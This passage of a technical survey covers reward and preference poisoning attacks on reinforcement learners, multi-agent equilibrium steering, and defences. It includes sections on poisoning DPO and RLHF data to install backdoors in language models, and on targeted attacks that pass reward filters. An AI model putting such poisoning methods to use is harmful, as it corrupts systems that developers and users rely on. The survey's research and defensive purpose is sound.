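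These tests are easier than a real attack. The experimenters flipped random labels and used the result as the target, so they knew a solution existed. They also never used more labels than features. If the vectors are linearly independent, the equations then have only one solution, which ordinary least squares would find without either algorithm. If an attacker started with a target policy, probably no set of flips would reach it exactly, since 50 labels can produce at most 2⁵⁰ policies in a space with 768 dimensions. With far more labels than features, targets are easier to approximate, but choosing the flips becomes a hard search.

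### What happens to language models

The broadest experiments are in *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 22 language models in eight scenarios with two types of attack. The attacks' effect had a log-linear relationship (unrelated to log-linear policies) with the share of poisoned data. Larger models weren't always more resistant, and some attacks also worked with triggers that hadn't appeared in the poisoned data.

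Poisoning a small share of the preference data can be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons installed harmful backdoors through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of labels manipulated models.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a large difference between what a model prefers and what it writes. The experiment trained two models, Pythia and Qwen, with DPO on data in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. The table shows how often each model preferred the attacker's answer in the poisoned training pairs, and how often the attack succeeded on new prompts after training.

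| Model | Preferred attacker's answer, before | After | Attack success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.5% | 98.7% | 30% |
| Qwen | 1.3% | 99.6% | 7% |

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests this may be because DPO trains the model to prefer one answer over another, without directly making the preferred answer likely. Suppose the attacker's answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and the rejected answer with ten in a billion. Training could reverse the preference by making the rejected answer a thousand times less likely, and the model would still almost never write the attacker's answer. This can't happen in the two-answer example, because lowering the probability of a must raise that of b. Some of the shortfall may also come from poor generalisation, since the preferences were measured on training pairs and the success rates on new prompts.

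RLHF has a different gap between preferences and behaviour, because the preferences train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. *RLHFPoison* (2023), which tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, notes that flipped labels therefore don't directly affect the reinforcement learning, which weakens the attack. A reward model that ranked answers more accurately for safety didn't always produce a safer language model either. But poisoned data may also reach the language model through fine-tuning. In the pipeline that *Best-of-Venom* (2024) attacked, the developer uses the preference data to train the reward model and also fine-tunes the language model on the preferred answers. Using separate data for these two steps made the attack less effective.

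### Large networks and narrow targets

The proofs for DPO rely on log-linear policies. In a neural network, the gradient change from flipping a label depends on the current weights, so it varies during training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that an attacker could still calculate the changes at the target and choose flips that cancel the gradient there. But training might never reach that point, because a network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero. Nika and colleagues leave open whether their attacks are feasible for more general policies.

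The attacker's goal also differs between the theory and the experiments. In the theory, the attacker wants a policy that is close to the target across all prompts, while attacks on language models usually aim for one narrow behaviour, such as a biased answer or a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a clean model is already within 0.0002 of a policy that misbehaves only on the trigger, by the distance that Nika and colleagues use. With ε = 0.01, the attack would therefore count as a success even if the attacker added nothing.

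A narrow target may also explain why poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough, when the two-answer example needed 31 flips in 100. If no clean comparison contains the trigger, little of the clean data counteracts the poisoned comparisons, so the attacker's position is closer to starting with no existing data. The number of poisoned comparisons needed might then depend much less on the size of the dataset, provided the network can learn to treat prompts with the trigger differently from other prompts.

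## How can an outsider choose the equilibrium that several learners reach?

The attacks described so far each steer one learner. When several learners share an environment, each one's best action depends on what the others do. When two driverless cars meet at a junction, each should go if the other waits, and wait if the other goes. An outsider who changes one car's rewards may therefore also change what the other car learns.

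The usual model is a Markov game, which is like an MDP except that all the learners act at the same time, and their combined actions (the joint action) determine the next state and each learner's reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reward design for one agent as a special case of mechanism design, in which a designer chooses rules to produce a desired result. That result is an optimal policy when there is one agent and an equilibrium when there are several.

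In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The junction has two obvious equilibria, since either car could be the one that goes. An outsider who wants the first car to go can't assume that the learners will settle on that equilibrium. The outsider has to remove the other one or make the target action a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other players do.

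Mohammadi and colleagues considered an attacker who steers a victim by controlling another agent. In the work below, the outsider controls none of the players and mostly changes what they receive.

### Promising payments

Suppose two learners play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is dominant because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

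*k-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) considers an outsider who can promise players extra money but can't fine them or forbid anything. The outsider assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as finding promises that leave only desired strategies undominated, while keeping the worst-case total payment as low as possible. Promises with a worst-case total of k are called a k-implementation.

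To get both learners to cooperate, the outsider can promise each one 2 for cooperating. Cooperating then yields 5 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and 2 against a defector, where defecting yields only 1. Defecting is therefore weakly dominated, and the outsider pays 4 in total when both cooperate. A smaller payment to either player wouldn't work, because that player would still do better by defecting against a cooperator.

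For a single target joint action a†, the same reasoning gives the cost in any game. It is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone:

$$k=\sum_i \max_{a_i}\big[R_i(a_i,a^\dagger_{-i})-R_i(a^\dagger)\big]$$

Here a†₋ᵢ is the other players' part of the target. If the target is already a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by deviating alone, so k is 0. At the junction, the outsider could promise each car a large sum for following the target when the other car doesn't. Following the target then becomes dominant for both cars, so both follow it and the outsider pays nothing. The players must still believe that the outsider could pay.

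In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outsider has to pay about 4 in every round. If the average payment fell towards zero, a no-regret learner would eventually find that defecting against a cooperator earned more. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games, the outsider can't steer no-regret players to the target with payments whose average goes to zero, even if it also chooses what information they receive.

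### Lowering payoffs off the target

An attacker who can lower payoffs as well as raise them can penalize defection instead of rewarding cooperation. The table shows changes that make the payoff for cooperating 0.1 higher than the payoff for defecting, whatever the other player does.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | With promised payments | With the attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 5 each | 3 each |
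| One defects | cooperator 0, defector 5 | cooperator 2, defector 5 | cooperator 0, defector 2.9 |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each | −0.1 each |

Once both learners cooperate, the attacker changes nothing. This is a non-target-only attack, but two learners give the attacker more freedom than one does. If payoffs couldn't go below 0, the attacker could leave the payoff for mutual defection at 1 and raise the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1.1. That changes the reward for a target action, but only in an outcome that doesn't occur when both learners cooperate.

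### Poisoning a shared set of records

In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) study learners that plan from a fixed set of records. Each learner sees everyone's actions but needs to see only its own rewards. The attacker changes the rewards in advance and tries to minimise the total absolute change.

Treating each learner as a separate single-agent problem can lead the attacker to change rewards unnecessarily. Suppose a learner gets 3 for action 1 if the other player also chooses action 1, and 1 if the other player chooses action 2. For action 2, it gets 2 or 0 in the same two cases. Action 1 is dominant, so an attacker who wants the learner to choose it doesn't need to change the rewards. But if the recorded rewards are mostly 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, an attacker who compares their averages and ignores the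 other player's choices will wrongly conclude that the learner prefers action 2.

Wu and colleagues instead make the target policy a dominant strategy for every learner in every state, including states that the target policy never reaches. The main constraint is

$$Q_i\big(s,(\pi^\dagger_i(s),a_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ Q_i\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every learner i, every other action a_i and every combination a₋ᵢ of the other learners' actions. The margin ι is in Q-values for the target policy. As in Ma and colleagues' program, fixing that policy in advance makes the constraints linear, and here the whole problem is a linear program.

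The attack doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm. It assumes that learners play such a dominant strategy when one exists, which is slightly stronger than assuming that they avoid dominated actions. Learners may also distrust averages based on few records, so the attacker makes the target dominant in every game that the records leave plausible. If each average reward could be wrong by up to ρ, rewards lie between −b and b, and the game lasts H steps, such an attack exists whenever

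$$\iota\ \le\ 2b-(H+1)\rho$$

With b = 1, H = 9 and ι = 0.1, each average must be accurate to within 0.19. The records must also include every joint action in every state at every step, because otherwise some learners cannot be made to adopt the chosen policy.

With one record of each outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and learners that treat their averages as exact, the attacker has to change the rewards by a total of 6.4. Each learner's preference for defecting has to fall by 2.1 when the other cooperates and by 1.1 when the other defects. If the learners allowed for errors of 0.2, each of these four reductions would grow by 0.4, raising the total to 8.

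The cost can grow exponentially with the number of learners. In the worst case, it is at least

$$N\,H\,|S|\,n\,A^{\,n-1}\,(2b+2\rho+\iota)$$

where n is the number of learners, A is the number of actions each one has, and N is the number of records for each joint action in each state at each step. With ten learners and two actions, the attacker has to convince each learner to follow the target against 512 combinations of the others' actions. Wu and colleagues regard this as the price of assuming so little about the learners.

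That exponential growth may not be much of an obstacle for an attacker who can rewrite the whole dataset, because the dataset grows exponentially too. It has to cover all Aⁿ joint actions, and each record contains n rewards. The bound per reward is (2b + 2ρ + ι)/A, which doesn't depend on the number of learners.

### Installing a random policy

Some games require unpredictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock soon loses to paper. A dominant strategy can't be random, because a player has no reason to randomise between two actions unless they are equally good.

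A later paper, *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), lets the outsider choose a target policy that randomises between actions. It covers only two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The outsider also chooses a range for the game's value, which is the first player's expected total reward in equilibrium. A well-meaning designer might want a value of 0, so that the game is fair. An attacker might want to favour one player, and might prefer a random target because most games have random equilibria, so a deterministic one could look suspicious.

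The outsider gives the players the exact altered rewards and assumes that they will find an equilibrium, by whatever method. The target therefore has to be the only one. In a game with one step, this requires every action that a player uses to earn the same against the opponent's mix, and every unused action to earn strictly less. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} R_{IJ} & -\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^{\top} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

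must also be invertible. I and J are the sets of actions that the two players use, and R_IJ contains the payoffs for those actions.

Only a square matrix can be invertible, so both players must use the same number of actions. Suppose the first player uses three actions and the second uses two. The first player's three probabilities and the value of the game make four unknowns. They must satisfy only three equations, two to keep the opponent indifferent and one to make the probabilities add up to 1. The first player could therefore change its probabilities slightly and still be in equilibrium.

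For a Markov game, the two players must use the same number of actions in every state at every step, and the chosen range must contain a value strictly between −Hb and Hb. Wu and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

Invertibility isn't a convex constraint, so the algorithm first solves a convex program without it, using small margins. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that has the target as its only equilibrium. The sum meets the invertibility condition with probability 1. As the margins and the added amount shrink, the size of the change to the game approaches the minimum. The algorithm took about 10 seconds on a laptop for games with 512 actions per player.

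One of their examples is a simplified version of two-finger Morra, a game of guessing fingers, in which the first player loses an average of 1/12 per round. The algorithm made the game fair without changing the equilibrium:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}2.04&-2.86\\-2.86&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The total change is about 0.327, only slightly less than the 0.333 needed to add 1/12 to every payoff. In a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the players in equilibrium used two actions a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. To make all five equally likely, the algorithm tripled the amount won or lost when the two most-used actions met and changed no other payoffs.

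Wu and colleagues distinguish the one-time cost of editing the payoffs from a "forever cost", which counts only changes to outcomes that players still reach in equilibrium. If the target is a fixed pair of actions, the outsider can usually leave that pair's payoff unchanged, so the forever cost is zero. The fair version of Morra has a forever cost of 1/12 per round, because someone has to make up the first player's average loss.

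Small changes in the rewards can also move a random equilibrium. Raising the 4 in the original Morra game to 4.1 moves the equilibrium probability of the first action from 0.583 to 0.587. This is a problem for an attacker who poisons records, because learners that allow for errors in their estimates account for many slightly different games, which generally don't share a random equilibrium. For this reason, the linear program in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023), which makes a target the only Nash equilibrium, only handles deterministic targets.

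### Learners that adapt to one another

Removing the other Nash equilibria may not be enough when the players learn by playing. Suppose a traffic light at the junction shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, so this is a correlated equilibrium, although the drivers aren't choosing independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player might gain by disobeying a particular signal, but wouldn't gain by committing to one action before seeing the signal.

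*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) notes that no-regret learning in a repeated game leads to the set of correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. The learners don't need a signal, since their shared history can coordinate them. An attacker therefore has to make sure that the learners can't settle into a coarse correlated equilibrium that avoids the target.

An outsider can choose the equilibrium by making each learner's target action a dominant strategy. If that action is better than any other by ι whatever the other learners do, the number of times a learner deviates from it is at most the learner's regret divided by ι, as in the attacks on a single learner.

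In the altered prisoner's dilemma, with a margin of 0.1 and a regret of √T, each learner defects at most 10,000 times in a million rounds. The attacker changes a payoff by at most 2.1 each time, so the total alteration for both learners is at most 42,000. With a margin of 2, each alteration can be as large as 4, but each learner defects at most 500 times, so the total is at most 4,000. As with a single learner, the smallest edit doesn't necessarily require the least alteration over time.

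*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who sits between the learners and the environment and can change rewards, replace actions or do both. Each learner has low regret compared with the best single policy it could have followed given what the others did. The attack counts as succeeding with little tampering if both the number of deviations from the chosen policy and the total tampering grow more slowly than T.

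**Replacing actions.** An attack that only replaces actions can fail even when the game lasts one step. For example, suppose two learners each get 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one defects and 0.1 if both defect, and the attacker wants both to defect. Because 0.1 is the lowest reward in the game, a learner that deviates gets at least that much whatever action the attacker substitutes, so defecting can at best tie with cooperating. To make defecting strictly better, the attacker would have to interfere when the learners comply, which would require a fixed amount of interference in every round.

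The attack works if every state has a joint action that is worse than the target joint action for every learner. When any learner deviates from the target, the attacker randomly replaces the learners' joint action with either the target or the worse one. With two learners, the attacker picks the target with probability one half if both deviate and three quarters if only one does. Each learner therefore does better on average by complying, whatever the other does.

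An attack that only changes rewards always works if rewards can take any value. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, it can fail for the same reason as with a single learner. In Liu and Lai's two-step example, deviating on the first step usually leads to a state where the target policy's actions earn high rewards. To lower those rewards, the attacker would have to keep intervening even after the learners comply, because compliant learners also reach that state a tenth of the time.

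Liu and Lai's reward attack avoids this problem when the target's rewards are high enough to leave room for a cut that outweighs any advantage a deviation might bring later. This condition is strict. If average rewards differ by up to 0.1 and nine steps remain, the target action's reward must exceed 0.9.

Rangi and colleagues' combined attack, which changes both actions and rewards, also works on several learners. It replaces each deviating action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. A learner that complies gets its usual reward even if the others deviate, because the attacker has corrected their actions. Each learner therefore faces an independent problem in which complying is better. With m learners, the total tampering is at most 2m times the regret bound divided by the smallest average reward for a target action. That smallest reward must again be positive.

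Liu and Lai also consider an attacker who has goals but no target policy, such as one who wants the first of three can-collecting robots to do well, however badly the others do. This attacker first explores the environment by overriding every action the learners take, while reporting a reward of 1 to all of them. It then gets the learners to adopt the best policy it found. Against a decentralised algorithm called V-learning, both the tampering and the attacker's shortfall grow at most as K^{2/3} over K episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so 1,000 times as many episodes would make each limit 100 times as high.

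The experimenters tested the attacks on V-learning in simulations of 10 million episodes. In the two-step game, the combined attack's total cost grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while the costs of the other two grew in proportion to it. All three attacks worked when the experimenters chose a target that met the conditions. The simulations had only two or three learners, and the attacker could intercept everything that passed between them and the environment. An attacker who could tamper with only one learner's rewards would have much less power.

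### How strong must the equilibrium be?

*Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brings these goals into one framework, which covers dominant-strategy, Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, along with versions that must hold from every state of a Markov game. In choosing among them, the designer makes an assumption about how the learners behave. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (2016) explains that each player in a strict Nash equilibrium has only one best response to the others. A player that randomises has several, so a strict Nash equilibrium can't be random. Strict correlated equilibria can still involve randomness, as with the traffic light, where each driver strictly prefers to obey a random signal.

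The choice affects how much the designer has to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, again with a margin of 0.1 and one record of each outcome, making mutual cooperation a strict Nash equilibrium takes a total reward change of 4.2, because each learner only has to prefer cooperating with a cooperator. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learners that begin by defecting may keep defecting. With a further change of 1.1, the designer can make one learner prefer cooperating with a defector too. That learner now always cooperates, the other responds by cooperating, and no other equilibrium remains. The total is 5.3, compared with 6.4 for making cooperation dominant for both. Stopping at 5.3 relies on the second learner working out, or finding by experience, what the first will do.

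In a zero-sum game, a strict Nash equilibrium is the only equilibrium. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) uses this fact for games whose payoffs must come from a fixed list, such as whole numbers of points. A zero-sum game needs at least three values on the list, because the first player's payoff at the target must be higher than what they would get by deviating and lower than what they would get if the second player deviated. In a game that isn't zero-sum, two values are enough to create a dominant strategy, because the designer can assign the higher value to target actions and the lower value to all others. With a fixed list, the designer doesn't need an arbitrary margin, and a dynamic programming algorithm finds the exact smallest change.

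## What can a learner do if its rewards may have been altered toward a target?

If an attacker can change rewards in any way, the altered rewards reveal nothing about the originals, so a learner can't guarantee any level of performance. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about the attacker. Corruption-robust learning algorithms are designed for limited total tampering, and their regret grows as the tampering increases. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes instead that the attacker makes the smallest change, in Euclidean norm, that gives the target policy a score at least ε higher than every other policy. The learner is a planner that is given the altered rewards and the transitions. It must find a policy that scores well under the original rewards, which it never sees.

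### Working backwards from the altered rewards

The learner can identify the target policy immediately, because it is the best policy under the altered rewards. It can also tell which other actions the attacker may have had to make less attractive. An attacker that changes the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy beats an alternative by the required margin, ε. The learner can therefore look for neighbours of the target policy, which differ from it in only one state, that score exactly ε below it.

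Write ψ^π(s, a) for the share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. A policy's score is then the sum of each reward times its share. If Θ is the set of suspect state-action pairs, the possible original rewards are

$$R=\widehat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0$$

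Compared with the rewards the learner sees, each possible original reward function gives more reward to what a suspect neighbour does and less to what the target policy does. The learner knows the directions of these differences but not their sizes α, which could be zero or very large.

The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case score over this set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \rho(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \widehat R\ \text{being the smallest sufficient change to}\ R\ \text{with margin}\ \epsilon$$

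If a policy overlaps more with the target than with some suspect neighbour, a large enough α makes its score arbitrarily low. The learner has to rule out such policies. For any other policy, the worst case is that every α is zero, so its worst-case score is its score under the altered rewards. The problem therefore becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\widehat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger},\,\psi\big\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every }(s,a)\in\Theta$$

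The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and ψ ranges over the shares that some policy can produce. Dividing ψ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

### The two-state example

Suppose the learner is equally likely to start in A or B, and the attacker has swapped the rewards, so the learner sees 0 for staying and 1 for moving. Ma and colleagues found this attack with a Q-value margin of 1. This attack is also the smallest change in Euclidean norm for a score margin of 0.95, so it satisfies the defence's assumption.

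Both neighbours of "always move" are worse than it by exactly 0.95, so the reward for staying may have been altered in both states. If the original rewards were the same in A and B, they must have been x for staying and 1 − x for moving, for some x of at least 0. The true value is x = 1, but x = 0 (no attack) and x = 10 are also possible.

A learner that stays with probability p scores

$$p\,x+(1-p)(1-x)=(1-p)+x\,(2p-1)$$

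If p is below 0.5, the score falls without limit as x grows. If p is 0.5 or more, the worst case is x = 0, where the score is 1 − p. The best choice is p = 0.5, which scores 0.5 whatever x is. The full set also includes rewards that differ between the two states, but the linear program gives the same policy.

Under the original rewards, the learner therefore earns 0.5 per step, compared with 0 for the target policy and 1 for the best policy. It doesn't recover the best policy because it can't rule out that the rewards it sees are genuine.

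### What if the learner doesn't know the margin?

The attacker is unlikely to announce ε. The learner can choose an upper limit, ε_D, and consider every margin up to it:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R,\,\epsilon}\ \rho(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \widehat R\ \text{being the smallest sufficient change to}\ R\ \text{with margin}\ \epsilon,\quad 0<\epsilon\le\epsilon_D$$

A learner that doesn't know the attacker's margin can find the smallest gap between the target policy and any neighbouring policy under the altered rewards. If the gap is within the limit, the learner treats it as the margin and solves the same linear program. If an attacker did change the rewards, and changed them no more than necessary, this gap equals the margin exactly, so the learner loses nothing by not knowing it beforehand. If the gap is above the limit, the learner concludes that nobody altered the rewards and follows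 the policy that looks best.

A limit that is too low removes the protection. With a limit of 0.5 in the two-state example, the gap is 0.95, so the learner treats the rewards as unaltered and always moves.

A limit that is too high harms a learner that nobody has attacked. Under the clean rewards, "always stay" beats its neighbours by only 0.05. If the limit is 0.05 or more, the learner treats "always stay" as a possible attack target, mixes the two actions equally and scores 0.5 instead of 1. It can avoid this loss by setting the limit below 0.05, but an attacker can then defeat the defence with a score margin of just over 0.05. That requires a change with a Euclidean norm of about 1.05, compared with just over 1 when there is no defence, so in this example a limit that does no harm gives almost no protection.

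### What the defence guarantees

If the assumptions hold and the limit is high enough, the learner scores at least as high under the original rewards as under the altered ones. It can compute its score under the altered rewards in advance, so it knows a lower bound on its score under the original ones. The target policy, however, could score arbitrarily low under the original rewards.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound the shortfall, meaning how far a policy's score is below the best possible under the original rewards. Write L_D for the defence's shortfall and L† for the target policy's:

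$$L_D\ \le\ \max\left\{\widehat\Delta,\ \frac{\zeta}{1+\zeta}\,(L_\dagger+\epsilon)+\widehat\Delta-\epsilon\right\}$$

Here Δ̂ is how far the defence falls below the target under the altered rewards, and ζ depends on how much different policies overlap with the suspect neighbours. In the two-state example, Δ̂ is 0.5 and ζ is about 1.85, so the bound is 0.82. The defence's actual shortfall is 0.5, and the target policy's is 1.

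The bound holds only if the defence policy leans towards each suspect neighbour at least as much as the target policy does. Otherwise, the defence policy can score arbitrarily far below the target policy under some possible original rewards. This is possible because the learner maximises its worst-case score, not its improvement over the target.

The defence is simplest when actions don't affect which state comes next. In each state, the learner chooses with equal probability among the target action and the suspect actions. In one example with seven actions, two tie for second place under the altered rewards, and one of those two was originally the best. The learner takes the top action and each of the tied actions a third of the time. When actions don't affect the next state, the factor multiplying the target's shortfall is one half, and no defence can do appreciably better in general.

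### Experiments with the defence

On the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used, the attacker's margin was 0.1 and the learner's limit was 0.2. Under the original rewards, the best policy scored 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03. The defence policy differed from the target policy in only one state, where it usually went left instead of right.

Banihashem and colleagues also tested the defence on a navigation task with nine states and a modified version of one of Ma and colleagues' mazes. In both environments, the defence scored well above the target policy whenever the limit was at least the attacker's margin. For a chain of 100 states, computing the defence took 1.83 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the attack.

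The defence relies on exact gaps, so the experimenters tested it by adding random noise to the rewards, either before or after the attack. The defence still did better than following the target. Noise added after the attack did more damage because it changed the gaps slightly, so the learner no longer recognised all the suspect actions. Allowing gaps to differ by 0.1 instead of 0.0001 helped with noisy rewards, but without noise it could lower the score, because the learner also suspected actions that the attack hadn't affected.

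### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker can exploit the same weakness deliberately. In the two-state example, the attacker could lower the altered reward for staying in B from 0 to −0.01. The neighbour that stays in B would then score slightly further below the target policy than the neighbour that stays in A, so the learner would suspect only staying in A. When in A, the learner would stay about half the time, but it would always move out of B, and its score under the original rewards would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. The Euclidean norm of the change would rise only from 2 to 2.005. Even if the learner allowed gaps to differ by 0.1, the attacker could avoid detection in B with a norm of about 2.05.

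With more states, the attacker could do more damage by leaving one unimportant rival at the smallest gap and pushing the others slightly further behind, so that the learner defends itself only against the unimportant one. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might adapt to the defence, for example by choosing a margin above the learner's limit, and leave the full game between attacker and learner to future work.

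The defence still works against some attacks that violate its assumption. One is the non-target-only attack that lowers the reward for staying to −1 and leaves moving at 0, which isn't the smallest change in Euclidean norm. Both neighbours still trail the target policy by 0.95, so the learner still mixes the actions equally and earns 0.5. The guaranteed minimum also holds, because an attacker who only lowers rewards can't make any policy look better than it is.

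The learner also has to know how the attacker measures the size of a change. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), the journal version of the paper, compare several cases:

| What the learner knows about the attacker's measure | Can it guarantee a minimum score? | Computing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Not applicable |
| It is a p-norm with finite p, but p is unknown | Yes | NP-hard |
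| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | Not always | NP-hard |
| Euclidean norm (ℓ2) | Yes | Convex program |
| Sum of changes (ℓ1) | Yes | Convex program |

The ℓ∞ result is a concern because this defence protects planners, and Rakhsha and colleagues consider the largest single change the better measure for attacks on planners.

### Learning the limit over repeated attacks

A learner that faces many attacks can adjust its limit over time. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) model this in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* as a game with T rounds, each with new rewards. In each round, the attacker chooses an attack parameter, such as the margin, and the learner chooses a defence parameter, such as the limit. The learner then finds out its policy's score under the original rewards, and both sides adapt.

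Their first algorithm uses Exp3, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options when you see only the result of the one you chose. Regret here is the shortfall against the best single defence parameter in hindsight. With D parameters to choose from, it is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{T\,D\ln D}$$

With 10 parameters and 10,000 rounds, this is about 480, or 0.05 per round, with scores between 0 and 1. In the worst case, regret must grow at least as fast as √T, even if the learner sees the original rewards after each round. If the rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm's regret grows as T^{1/3}, T^{1/4} or log T, depending on how quickly the attacker's strategy changes. Defences that ignore the altered rewards or the structure of the attack can have regret proportional to T.

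Even with low regret, the learner may not recover its original performance, since the best limit may leave it with half the reward, as in the two-state example. The results also assume that the learner knows the form of the attack, so they don't cover an attacker who unexpectedly makes one gap slightly larger. They further assume that after each round the learner receives a true score that the attacker can't alter, which many learners wouldn't have.

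### Choosing a policy before the attacker responds

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats defense as a Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits to a policy first and the attacker then chooses the best response. The attacker may alter states, observations, actions and rewards, but only within a set of permitted changes. The paper does not assume that the attacker tries to keep its changes to a minimum.

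For a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted alterations, so finding the best attack is usually easy. Finding the best defence is NP-hard, even approximately, when the attacker can falsify what the learner observes. If the learner always sees the true state and the task has a fixed length, it can work backwards from the last step. When the attacker can replace actions, for example, the learner computes

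$$V_h(s)=\max_a\ \min_{a'\in \mathrm{BR}_h(s,a)}\Big\{r_h(s,a')+\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

BR_h(s, a) is the set of the attacker's best replacements when the learner chooses a at step h. Randomising doesn't help the learner here, because the attacker sees the chosen action before responding. It helps in the two-state defence because the attacker has already set the rewards, and the learner is hedging against what the original rewards might have been.

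McMahan and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two corners. The best undefended policy earned 3 without an attack, but −100 when the attacker falsified its observations and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. The defended policy took a route between the two corners and still earned 3. The example favoured the defence, because the learner knew where attacks could happen and had an equally short safe route.

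This game only partly fits policy teaching, because the learner's policy is already fixed when the attack begins. The learner's payoff also includes any false rewards it receives, so a reward attack does harm just by reporting a lower number. The method can handle policies that depend on past experience, which would include a learning algorithm, but a policy that described a whole learning process would be impractically large.

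For the Euclidean norm, the 2021 defence needs only a linear program, so it can be computed efficiently in that case, contrary to McMahan and colleagues' claim that it can't.

### Detecting and certifying

McMahan and colleagues recommend better detection to limit what an attacker can do unnoticed, because their own defence is useless if the attacker is too powerful. Tashman and Cherkaoui use a simple filter in their simulated radio network. The learner clips each reward to the range from −2 to 2, then discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the average of recently accepted rewards. The first 10 rewards must be clean to give the filter a baseline. Tashman and Cherkaoui report that the filter maintained performance under attack, but their attacker had no target policy and only shrank rewards or reversed their sign when the learner was doing well.

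A targeted attack can pass this filter. Suppose the two-state learner's first 10 rewards are five 0s and five 1s. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the filter accepts anything from −0.5 to 1.5. It would discard the −1 that the non-target-only attack gives for staying. But it would accept every reward in the swap, because it only checks whether a reward is unusual, not whether it belongs to the action the learner took.

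Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) address attacks that make a chosen policy look optimal in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train the learner in several environments, which should help most when the attacker can't tamper with all of them consistently. Tashman and Cherkaoui rate the computational demands of this approach as high.

A certificate is a proof that a limited attack can't change the learner's behaviour. Banihashem and colleagues mention an approach that combines several policies to certify the result against a limited number of changes to the training data. The learner can split its records into separate parts, train a policy on each and let the policies vote. If 40 of 50 policies choose one action and 10 choose another, an attacker must corrupt at least 15 parts to force a tie.

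This suits attacks that change a few records, but it offers little protection against Ma and colleagues' Euclidean attacks, which could alter every part of the data. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite another certified defence for stored data, which they consider to need a great deal of computation. It is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. Both kinds of certificate limit the attacker's influence, but neither shows that the learner's policy was good to begin with.

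### Widening the gap between good and bad actions

A designer can also try to make the learner harder to mislead before any attack happens. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is much better than the others. They proved that a Q-learner is safe if alterations stay below a limit, which is proportional to the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other action across all states.

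In the two-state example, raising the reward for staying from 1 to 3 increases the gap in Q-values from 1 to 3. The guaranteed safe cap rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the cap that a fixed attack has to exceed rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The larger gap helps if the attacker can change each reward only up to a fixed amount, but not if they can report any reward in the normal range, because they can still swap the rewards and report 0 for staying and 3 for moving.

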